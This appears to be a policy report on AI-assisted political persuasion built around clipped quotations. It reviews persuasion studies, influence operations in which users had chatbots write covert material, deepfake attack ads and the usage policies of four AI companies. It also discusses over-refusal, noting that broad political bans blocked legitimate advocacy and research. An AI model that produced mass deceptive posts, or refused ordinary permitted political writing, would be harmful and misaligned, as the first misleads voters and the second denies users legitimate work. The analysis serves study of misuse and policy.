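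In a more recent study, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people discuss social issues with one, three or five chatbots. They kept the content of the conversation the same and changed only the number of apparent speakers. People felt more social pressure from a group of chatbots than from one, and moved further towards the chatbots' position. This study is the closest match to mass variation because it separates the number of voices from the number of arguments. However, a live discussion is harder to ignore than a social media feed.

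A large batch of posts deceives readers in this way only if the speakers are invented. If they are, the batch deceives readers even when every post quotes the councillor in full. A company can therefore object to the invented speakers without deciding whether the quotation misleads.

### Tailoring the message

A user might also ask for one version aimed at parents and another at pensioners. Plenty of evidence shows that AI-written political messages persuade people, but less shows that matching them to the reader adds much. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave 8,221 Americans no article, an article from a real propaganda campaign, or one written by the older model GPT-3. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the campaign's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's,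 which were not tailored to the reader.

In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring messages to readers makes them more persuasive. They had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people, with some messages tailored to the reader's age, politics and other characteristics. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not reliably more persuasive than the rest.

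Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the average change in people's attitudes. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more effective, and the most persuasive models tended to make more inaccurate claims. Conversations were about 40 to 50% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, and a batch of short posts is much more like the written message than a conversation.

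Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In online debates among 900 people, GPT-4 given basic personal details about its opponent had 81% higher odds of increasing the opponent's agreement than a human debater. Without those details, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. The model could adjust its argument during the debate, which a post cannot do, so the smaller estimates are probably a better guide to the library posts.

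Tailoring can also annoy people. McGlone (2026) lists an unpublished manuscript on health messages that use data about the recipient. Its title reports that intrusive tailoring provokes "reactance", meaning resistance to a message that people feel is pushing them, and that this undermines the results. A message for "pensioners on your street" may lose readers who wonder how the writer knows where they live.

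### From more posts to more harm

Researchers have found that an out-of-context quotation can leave a false impression that outlasts the correction, and that a true statement can mislead about as well as a lie. More apparent speakers can also increase persuasion, at least in a discussion. These findings bear on parts of the argument for restricting mass variation, which is often that misleading quotations persuade people, so an assistant that writes two hundred of them causes two hundred times the harm, or at least much more. But each finding concerns people who were paying attention to the material, and most posts never get that attention.

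Data from Twitter give a rough idea of the limits on reach. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that posts from vaccine-sceptical communities went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200 as moderation policies changed. Suppose our user spreads two hundred library posts across new accounts with 50 followers each. At those rates, the whole batch would get between 20 and 50 retweets, the same as a single post from an account with 10,000 followers. New accounts with no real community would probably get fewer.

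The number of posts can also change without a matching change in the attention they receive. Facebook removed some antivaccine content during the pandemic, yet *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture (2023)* found no fall in overall engagement with such content. The study examined removal, so it doesn't show what adding posts would do, but it suggests that counting posts is a bad way to estimate how much people are reading.

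These limits matter less in some settings. Paid advertising buys attention directly. In a public consultation, an official may have to read every submission, so two hundred letters would reach their intended reader without anyone sharing them. A neighbourhood group with 300 active members is small enough for eighty posts to dominate. In a consultation or a small group, the false impression that many residents wrote independently may do more damage than the quotation. Large batches also give the user more chances to find a version that spreads, though how much this helps depends on whether the user can test the versions on a real audience.

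The argument also assumes that the assistant makes a difference. A determined campaigner could write one clipped post by hand and pay to promote it, so refusing to write another 199 would prevent very little. But someone without the time or money to do this might give up. Persuasion experiments can't measure how common each case is, because participants see the messages whether or not anyone would have written them without help.

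Researchers could test the disputed step more directly by showing one group a single post with the councillor's clipped words, a second group twenty variations from one account, and a third group the same twenty from different accounts. A fourth group would see a post with the whole sentence. Everyone would then say what they think the councillor wants, read the full sentence, and answer again a week later. Comparing the first two groups would show what repetition adds, and comparing the second and third would show what the extra accounts add. To estimate harm outside the laboratory, the researchers would still need to know how many people see such posts in everyday use.

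## How AI-assisted campaigns have used genuine material

Companies that run AI assistants see some real influence operations, because the people who run them often prepare their material with a chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described nine operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI reported on similar campaigns in June, August and October. Several of them used genuine material, such as news stories, polls and social media posts. The operators usually mixed it with invented claims, and nearly all of them hid who they were.

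### A news network for hire

One operation ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

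The agency had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others that real journalists had published. It rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and it added political angles to stories that had none. It also moved whole stories to unrelated regions without their original context. Someone who saw only one version of a story could easily take it for ordinary slanted journalism.

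Anthropic described these tactics in general terms and did not show a rewritten article alongside its source, so outsiders can't judge how often the network misrepresented the people quoted in the original articles.

The network seems to have worked for whoever paid. It published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supporting the government's position. On 11 September 2025, its sites posted nearly identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspected that the network had a customer with a stake in that conflict but could not confirm it. Most of the articles Anthropic found had drawn little response from real readers.

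### Russian state-media desks

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news group. This user wrote articles in Russian based on opinion polls, news from Romania and Moldova, and the opposition's social media posts. Sputnik Moldova and the state agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and other outlets repeated them, so several outlets seemed to have confirmed the same story independently.

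Of the material in Anthropic's nine cases, the opposition posts are closest to the councillor's clipped sentence, because real people wrote them. But journalists translate and report political posts every day, and Anthropic did not say whether these articles distorted the posts. In Anthropic's clearest example of deception by the same user, the former editor spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

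In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. This resembles cutting the condition from the councillor's sentence, since both remove words that readers need to judge how much to believe.

### Real news and false commenters

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first group asked in Chinese for English comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They then posed as Americans on X and posted the comments beside links to legitimate news stories about power prices. OpenAI thought these users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

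OpenAI did not say these comments were false. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations of such campaigns, said that the debate about data centres "existed already", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). An American who posted the same comment under their own name would have been taking part in that debate. The campaign deceived readers about who was speaking, so OpenAI could object to it without deciding how much data centres add to household bills.

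OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it wants more data centres and, as The Next Web pointed out, benefits if people think the opposition is partly foreign. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said his team had found little sign of coordinated Chinese efforts on the subject. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of the users it banned, but it is a good reason not to suspect other critics of data centres.

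The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Criticism of tariffs is ordinary political opinion, but the group also asked for comments that used antisemitic tropes. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, though OpenAI's models did not appear to have written those posts.

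A campaign that OpenAI exposed in August borrowed genuine writing more directly. Russian-linked accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body in Israel. According to the security company Bitdefender, OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute also used real researchers' names. Even an accurate article, when copied, can mislead readers about the organization that publishes it.

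### How far the campaigns spread

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020). A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category Three operation reaches both. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media amplify it and Category Five when celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people do. It reaches Category Six if it provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

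The table lists the ratings for Anthropic's nine cases and OpenAI's two from June. For each case, it shows separately what was genuine, what was invented, and who was hidden.

| Campaign | Genuine material | Invented claims or documents | Hidden identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Journalists' articles, rewritten | Fabricated news stories | Fake newsrooms, reporters and commenters | Two |
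| Russian state-media desks | News, polls, opposition posts | Claims about President Sandu | Russian origin hidden behind chains of outlets | None given |
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic | None described | Forged government documents | Russian control of a local station's output | Four |
| Malaysian election platform | News articles, rewritten | Allegations against an opposition politician | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
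| Iranian state bodies | Security services' public reports | False claims credited to Western institutes | State messages posing as independent voices | Three |
| Bangladeshi news videos | None described | At least 300 false stories | Little described | Three |
| Iranian exile group | An activist's posts, copied for their style | A false headline and a fabricated video | Impersonation of the activist | Two |
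| Kenyan political posts | A minister's decision on electricity prices | None identified | Posts made to look like ordinary citizens' | One |
| United Arab Emirates campaign | Current events | None specified | Front charity, ghost-written UN testimony, fake accounts | Three |
| Data-centre comments | Links to real news stories | None identified | Users posing as Americans | None given |
| Tariff comments | A real trade dispute | False data-breach claims by related accounts | Probably fake X accounts | One |

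The Kenyan case is the clearest example of mass variation. One user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user had already chosen the message, so Claude mainly supplied volume and the appearance of authenticity. Anthropic found no sign that the posts influenced real people. The same user used the same process to advertise shops, so little can be inferred about the purpose of posts from their number.

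The operation with the highest rating in the table already had a radio station. Its material aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded. Local news outlets also carried the material, but the rating is probably due more to control of the station than to anything Claude wrote.

OpenAI has since reported a campaign that spread further. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category Five. The operators ran a research centre whose local employees did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI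 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research, while the operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, so a rule about campaign posts would have missed most of their requests.

The scale does not measure whether a message is true. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* says it works for operations that need to go viral, but less well for those that do not need wide exposure. The Emirati campaign, for example, wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where the only aim was to reach a small audience. Letters to a public consultation might likewise rate no higher than Category One.

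### Looking for a campaign that used only genuine quotations

No AI company seems to have published a case of a covert campaign that relied only on genuine quotations. Advertising by American political parties comes closer, although its sponsors name themselves.

During the government shutdown of October 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told Punchbowl News, "Every day gets better for us." The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, put the line in a 30-second video. An AI-generated Schumer repeats it and grins, and a narrator says the shutdown is making things worse across America "and Democrats love it". According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), Schumer went on to explain that his party had prepared for the dispute and had known health care would be the focus.

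With that explanation restored, readers would learn that Schumer was talking about his party's position in the standoff. They might still fairly call the remark callous, but they would have much less reason to think he was enjoying the damage. The NRSC's communications director replied to critics, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." Romney's adviser had defended the 2011 advertisement in much the same way.

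Only the words were Schumer's, however. Punchbowl had published them as text, so the NRSC invented the voice, the grin and the repetition. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, said the committee could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer instead. That would have avoided the fake footage, but viewers would still have missed Schumer's explanation.

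In March 2026 the NRSC released an 85-second advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reads his old social media posts aloud. PolitiFact (2026) confirmed that the posts were real but the footage was fake. The fake Talarico also praises the posts, with remarks such as "Oh, this one is touching". In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, the CNN reporter Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made these remarks.

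The advertisement also changes the meaning of one of the real posts. In 2021 Talarico wrote, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." He was discussing recent mass shootings, according to The Texas Tribune. In the NRSC's transcript, a second voice repeats only "White men" after this line, and the press release describes the post as calling white men the greatest threat. Without the word "radicalized", a claim about extremists becomes a claim about white men in general. The advertisement carried a small "AI GENERATED" label, which could warn viewers about the footage but not about the change to the post's meaning.

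### What British fact-checkers recorded

Most of the AI-made deception that fact-checkers record is fabrication. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 on confirmed or suspected AI content. Most of the items impersonated a person or group or showed an invented event. Fifty-eight misrepresented what politicians had done or thought, usually through synthetic video or audio. Several had Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing measures that did not exist, such as a limit of two flights a year.

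The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items substantively false or misleading. The other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. One of these was an artificial picture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in American custody, at a time when American forces really had detained him. The picture gave viewers a correct idea of what had happened, whereas a genuine quotation taken out of context can mislead them.

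AI-related checks made up 24% of Full Fact's output in this period, compared with 8% a year earlier. But fact-checkers find AI content largely by looking for flaws in pictures and sound, which provided evidence in 68 cases, or for watermarks, which they found in 36. A written post built around a real quotation has no such visual or audio flaws. Only two of the 112 items featured text from a chatbot. The study therefore can't show how often people use assistants to write misleading posts around genuine words. In Yi's collection of misleading claims, which was not limited to AI content, fabrication and alteration accounted for only 16.1%.

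### Why the published cases are not typical

Anthropic acknowledged that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and said it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. It also notes in its definition of an influence operation that the people behind one typically conceal its origin, sponsorship or coordination, so it is unsurprising that hidden identities appear in nearly every row of the table.

The way investigators find campaigns narrows the selection further. Anthropic connected the French websites through their shared hosting, and it began its Kenyan and Central African investigations after outside tips. A resident who asks for eighty misleading posts about the councillor and publishes them openly would leave few such clues. The companies cannot see what people do with downloadable models on their own computers, and OpenAI noted that Chinese influence work emphasizes such models.

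Some requests are also hard to classify even when a company sees them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where a request's significance depends on its context. Many requests for posts about a genuine quotation would fall in that zone.

The low ratings should be read with similar caution. Anthropic often bans users while they are still preparing a campaign, so some operations may have failed because it stopped them early. It also can't see what happens to material once users take it elsewhere, so it has to rely on public evidence and other companies' data. Neither company compares its cases with the number of people who asked for similar political posts for honest reasons, so readers can't tell from these reports how common misuse is among such requests.

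## What AI companies' usage policies already cover

Nearly all the operators in those published cases hid who they were, so Anthropic and OpenAI could ban them without judging what they had written. If a resident posts the councillor's clipped words under their own name, a company that objects has to rely on its rules about content.

The current usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot) contain no clause about genuine quotations taken out of context, but all four ban deception more broadly. Whether a ban applies to the library posts depends on a few words, such as "misleading", "deceive" and "candidate", and none of the companies explains how to decide whether something misleads.

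It is easier to compare the policies if the requests stay the same. Suppose a user knows the councillor's full sentence and record, and will publish everything openly. The user makes three requests:

- eighty posts built around "I would close the library" (mass variation)
- a page headed "What the councillor says about our library" that quotes the four complaints about the heating bill and none of the thirty speeches in the library's defence (selective compilation)
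- a post with the councillor's whole sentence under a photograph of the library locked for repairs (recontextualization)

### Anthropic's ban on misleading information

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, as announced on 8 October in the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The policy's disinformation section forbids users to produce or spread "deceptive or misleading information" about people, groups, organizations or events.

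Because the clause covers "misleading" material, the defence that Romney's adviser offered in 2011, that the words were genuine, doesn't work. The clause also doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a resident who found the clipped words online and believed them would break it too. It applies to anyone who creates such material, so the user breaks it by having Claude write the posts, even if nobody publishes them.

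A second clause, in the section on democratic processes, bans "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" and gives candidates, parties and policies as examples. A council budget is a political matter even when no election is near, so this clause probably applies to the library posts too.

Both the eighty posts and the photograph fit these clauses well. The photograph misleads readers about an event by making them think the councillor's remark was connected to the locked doors. The page of complaints is harder to classify because each quotation is accurate and complete, and the page misleads only by implying that the four together represent the councillor's view. The heading creates most of that impression, and the page would be fair if the user changed it to "The councillor's complaints about the heating bill". One reviewer might apply the clause to the original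 page, while another might reply that critics have never had to make their opponents' case.

Anthropic has separate rules on hidden identity. It had spread them across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, but in November it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns, both political and commercial. Users may not invent people or accounts to mislead readers about "how widely a view is held". This clause would apply if the user wanted the eighty posts to look like the work of eighty residents, even if every post quoted the councillor in full. Users also may not conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials, or misrepresent the authorship of content they plant in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw answers from.

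Some ordinary campaigning comes close to breaking these clauses. Suppose the library supporters' group writes eighty accurate posts and gives one to each of its members, who are real people and hold the view they are posting. But Anthropic also bans distributing content through "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide that it comes from a common source. The group hides nothing if it says openly that it supplied the wording. It is more likely to break the rule if it asks members to pretend they wrote the posts themselves, although supporters of local causes have long signed form letters.

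Anthropic bans automated messages to voters or public officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A user who had software send two hundred letters to a public consultation without disclosing that AI wrote them would break this rule, even if the letters were accurate. It is less clear whether the rule covers letters that Claude drafts and residents send by hand.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives further guidance for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as posting or sending messages with little supervision. It bans automated influence operations and artificial likes or comments, among other uses. This would matter if the user asked Claude to publish the eighty posts as well as write them, but it doesn't help decide whether a quotation is fair.

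### OpenAI's limits on campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people". The banned uses include deceit, spam, impersonation and defamation. Someone who knows the councillor's whole sentence and publishes five words of it is trying to deceive readers, so the general ban ought to apply. OpenAI's wording leaves a little more room for argument than Anthropic's, because "deceive" usually implies a purpose, and the paltering experiments suggest that some users who clip a quotation will sincerely deny that they are deceiving anyone.

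OpenAI's rule on political campaigning is more specific, and it applies whether or not the messages are true. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help page, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. The advocacy can be implied, and the rule applies to every user, including people with no connection to a campaign.

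How OpenAI would treat the library posts therefore depends on whether a vote is coming. If the councillor is standing for re-election, OpenAI's policy bars the user's eighty posts, whether they quote five words or the whole sentence. If the town is about to vote on a ballot measure to close the library, the policy also bars the supporters' group's eighty accurate messages. If no vote is coming, a reviewer would have to rely on the ban on deceit. OpenAI also bans lobbying, which might include posts that press the council to change its budget, but the help page defines only campaigning.

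OpenAI allows campaign staff to use its tools to write internal memos, summarize public records for their own use, and draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. A campaign could therefore ask for a private briefing that collects the councillor's four complaints, but publishing it as a full account of the councillor's views might break the ban on deceit.

Under these distinctions, a rival candidate could ask ChatGPT for a speech built on the clipped words without breaking the campaigning rule, because a person would deliver it. Only the general ban on deceit would prohibit the request. Volunteers who asked for a batch of posts for the same election would break the campaigning rule even if every post were accurate. Having a person check each message wouldn't make the posts acceptable if they were individualized or aimed at particular groups, such as one version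 for parents and another for pensioners.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lists translation and everyday writing among the things campaigns may do. But the help page prohibits any campaign workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a leaflet for voters into three more languages seems to fit both descriptions.

OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is a reason for caution about AI-written campaigning in general and has little to do with accuracy. The rule is practical because a reviewer can apply it without finding the transcript of a council meeting, but it means OpenAI also turns away campaigners who quote their opponents fairly.

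The company has worried about volume since at least February 2021, when it clarified that it did not permit "Tweet and Instagram generators", according to the changelog in its usage policies. The current policies contain no such general ban, but the help page still lists posts and comments among the campaign material that people may not produce at scale.

### Google and SpaceXSI

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (17 December 2024) applies to the Google products that refer to it. It bans several kinds of misleading claim, including claims "related to governmental or democratic processes", but only when the user makes them "in order to deceive". A councillor's remark at a budget meeting is arguably related to a governmental process, but a reviewer could read the phrase more narrowly, as covering false claims about how to vote or how a council reaches its decisions.

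If the narrow reading is right, Google could still apply its ban on "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", which seems broad enough to cover all three requests, though the neighbouring words suggest that Google mainly had schemes to cheat people in mind. Google also forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others". Read literally, that covers angry posts that quote the councillor accurately but not calm posts that misquote.

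The requirement of intent protects a resident who passes on a clipped quotation in good faith. That seems fair to the resident, but reviewers often can't determine a user's intent. The request may contain only five words and a councillor's name, with nothing to show whether the user has seen the rest of the sentence. Anthropic's wording lets a reviewer judge the post first and consider the user's motives when deciding what to do about it.

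Google is the only one of the four with a broad exception for worthwhile purposes. It may allow otherwise prohibited uses because of "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy doesn't mention journalism, but *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the blog post that introduced the exceptions, does. A reporter who reproduces a misleading advertisement to explain it should therefore be allowed to, and so should a teacher who wants examples for a class on propaganda. Neither is guaranteed an exception, because Google says only that it "may" make them.

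Anthropic's exceptions are narrower. It permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but only as an exception to its ban on impersonation and fake personas. Its ban on misleading information has no such exception, and the policy mentions journalism only in its section on surveillance. A labelled classroom example misleads nobody, so a sensible reviewer would not need an exception to allow it. The same is true of a joke compilation like the one ThinkProgress made of Romney's remarks, provided the explanation stays attached.

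The phrase closest to out-of-context quotation is in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, which forbids portraying any person "in a false light". The term comes from American privacy law. In many states, people can sue over publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of them, even if it does not damage their reputation.

The phrase describes many out-of-context quotations, but its placement weakens it. SpaceXSI gives it as an example of violating someone's privacy or right of publicity, under a general instruction to comply with the law. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the company means only what a court would recognize as false light. The library posts might not meet that standard, since many people would not find it highly offensive to be described as wanting to close a library.

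Another SpaceXSI clause may fit better because it forbids "materially misrepresenting" documents, records, evidence or other information. The minutes of the budget meeting are a record, and the five-word version misrepresents them. "Materially" also recalls the U.S. Supreme Court's test in the Masson case. But the clause begins with falsifying, forging and fabricating, and its other examples include credentials and signatures, so SpaceXSI may have had forged paperwork in mind.

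SpaceXSI bans spamming and fake accounts but has no rule specifically about elections or campaign messages. One of its headings includes the words "don't mislead", but the sentence beneath it is only about circumventing safeguards.

### The three requests compared

The table applies to users who publish openly and know the full source. "Arguably covered" means a reviewer could reasonably apply the policy's wording to the request or decline to.

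| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass variation: eighty posts using the five clipped words | Covered: "misleading information about a group, entity, or person" | Covered if the councillor is a candidate: "scaled campaign messaging". Otherwise arguably covered: "manipulate or deceive people" | Arguably covered: "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" | Arguably covered: "materially misrepresenting" records |
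| Selective compilation: a page of four complaints | Arguably covered: "misleading information", although each quotation is accurate | Arguably covered: "deceit" | Arguably covered: "other deceptive actions" | Arguably covered: "false light" |
| Recontextualization: the whole sentence under a photograph of the locked library | Covered: "misleading information", which includes information about events | Arguably covered: "manipulate or deceive people" | Arguably covered: "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" | Arguably covered: "false light" |

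No cell is marked "not covered", because every company has some general ban on deception that a determined reviewer could apply to out-of-context quotations. This supports the argument against a separate misuse category. If a company already forbids misleading information about people, a new category for quotations would lengthen its policy without forbidding anything new.

But in nine of the twelve cells, the answer depends entirely on how a reviewer reads a general word. Two reviewers at the same company could treat the same request differently, and a user who had read the policy couldn't predict which of them would be right. Supporters of a separate category can fairly argue that it would be useful for settling such cases, but an explanatory note with a few examples might work just as well.

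The supporters' group, by contrast, wants eighty posts that quote the councillor's whole sentence, all under the group's name. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI have no obvious objection, unless the group posts often enough to count as spam. OpenAI would refuse if the posts opposed a candidate or a ballot measure. OpenAI's clearest rule about mass variation is therefore the only one of these rules that treats accurate and misleading posts alike.

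The companies have more specific rules about synthetic media. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness or voice without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". Anthropic forbids undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate. The small label on the Republicans' Talarico advertisement might satisfy a rule about disclosure, but a reviewer who objected to the missing word "radicalized" would need to use the broader rules against misleading or deceiving people.

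### Why Anthropic dropped its ban on political advocacy

Anthropic once had a stricter rule on politics than OpenAI has now, and its reasons for dropping that rule are relevant to anyone considering an outright ban on these requests.

Anthropic's first listed policy, effective in September 2023, covered the subject briefly, banning "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns" and misleading comments or reviews. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, went much further. It forbade users to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and banned lobbying, which it defined broadly enough to include campaigns to sway public opinion on specific policies. Those rules would have barred the supporters' group from asking Claude for even one of the eighty posts in defence of the library.

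The same version banned campaigns that use false or misleading information "to discredit or undermine individuals, groups, entities or institutions", which closely describes the posts about the councillor. It already had a clause against misleading information about a person, but that clause referred to people who "create and disseminate" such material. The current wording is "create or disseminate", which makes the rule easier to apply to a draft that nobody has published.

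In August 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it would relax its political rules. The company said it had thought a broad ban appropriate while the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown, but users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the rules applied only to political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. Anthropic didn't publish how many legitimate requests the old rule had stopped.

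The 2026 policy loosened the rules again in two places. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the 2025 text and found that Anthropic had removed a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign can now ask Claude to adapt an accurate message to individual voters, if the campaign follows the privacy rules and the bans on deception. Research on persuasion suggests this is a modest concession, since tailoring seems to make messages only slightly more persuasive.

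The other change concerns published media. Anthropic used to classify automatically generated content for outside readers as a high-risk use, so a qualified person had to review certain kinds of output and the publisher had to disclose the use of AI. Rijo notes that Anthropic has removed this category from the high-risk list. The removal matters most for selective compilations. If a local news site uses software to collect and publish politicians' remarks on a subject, an editor who knows the town might notice that thirty speeches are missing. Anthropic no longer requires that review, although the site would still be responsible for anything misleading it published.

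Anthropic's rules have covered the misleading library posts throughout the changes since June 2024. The biggest change was to accurate advocacy, which Anthropic banned in 2024 and now largely permits. A company that tried a similar ban, refusing all bulk requests about politicians' words, would probably receive the same complaints.

OpenAI's current rule is narrower than the one Anthropic abandoned. It covers only large-scale messaging about candidates, parties or ballot measures, so a person can still get help with a political essay or speech. It probably obstructs less legitimate work than Anthropic's old ban did, but it still blocks legitimate work by campaign volunteers.

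### What the companies are known to enforce

None of the four companies seems to have reported banning a user whose only offence was publishing, under their own name, a genuine quotation out of context. It is therefore unclear whether the companies enforce the clauses that cover such requests.

The campaigns in Anthropic's September threat report took place between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted each of them and then adjusted its safeguards. This is good evidence that the company enforces its rules on fake personas and concealed sponsorship, but weak evidence that it enforces the clause on misleading information, because it could have banned nearly all of those users without that clause.

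Larger figures are even less informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Anthropic can act against accounts for breaking any of its policies, including its rules about which countries it serves, so the total doesn't show how many people lost access over political posts.

For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic also looked for political misuse in 250,000 ordinary conversations from one week. About 0.51% of conversations in the United States on its consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that violated its election policies. If that second share applies to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, which is too few to show how the company handles any particular kind of deception. The figure also includes only violations that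 were detected, and a system without the rest of the speech may treat a request to write posts around a real quotation as harmless.

Futurism's *This is what it took?* described an early case in which OpenAI stopped a firm from marketing ChatGPT for political use. The news site Semafor thought this was the first known case of OpenAI policing how other companies advertised its technology. The advertising was public and easy to find, but it was much harder to police what individual users asked ChatGPT to write.

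During an earlier American election campaign, Mozilla Foundation researchers used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalized campaign advertisements for several types of voter in about five minutes. OpenAI banned applications for political campaigning at the time, and the researchers concluded that the company was not enforcing its policy. OpenAI has since replaced its models and revised its rules, so the result may no longer hold. Anyone could repeat the test cheaply, and it would be worth adding posts built on a clipped quotation to see whether the model treats them differently from accurate ones.

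Anthropic has lowered its threshold for acting. As Rijo points out, the 2025 policy allowed it to restrict or close an account if it "learned" of a violation, while the new one requires only that it "suspect" one. The new policy also adds milder responses, such as a warning. This combination could work well for clipped quotations, since a warning does little harm to a user who made a mistake and may prompt them to look up the source. But because "misleading" is such a broad word, the lower threshold could expose people to penalties for fair criticism that someone has reported. OpenAI's policy allows users to appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

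Anthropic states that a user blocked by one of its automatic safeguards has not necessarily broken its usage policy. The model may also decline a request that the policy permits, or help with one that the policy forbids, because the company trains it on a separate behaviour specification.

Outsiders could judge enforcement much better if companies published how many warnings, blocks and bans they issued under each clause and how many they later reversed. Even a sample of twenty anonymized decisions about misleading information on a person would help show whether reviewers look up the source of a quotation before they act.

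## Deciding what to do with a single request

A reviewer with the minutes of the budget meeting can work out whether a post misrepresents the councillor. An assistant has to answer within seconds and may have only five words and a name. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's essay on how it writes its behaviour specification, acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the text. So it makes sense to start with what the assistant can check, and to guess about the user only when the answer depends on that guess.

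### Five questions in order

1. Is the source available?
2. Would the requested text change the speaker's meaning?
3. What purpose does the user state or make evident?
4. Who will appear to be speaking?
5. How many versions does the user want, and for what?

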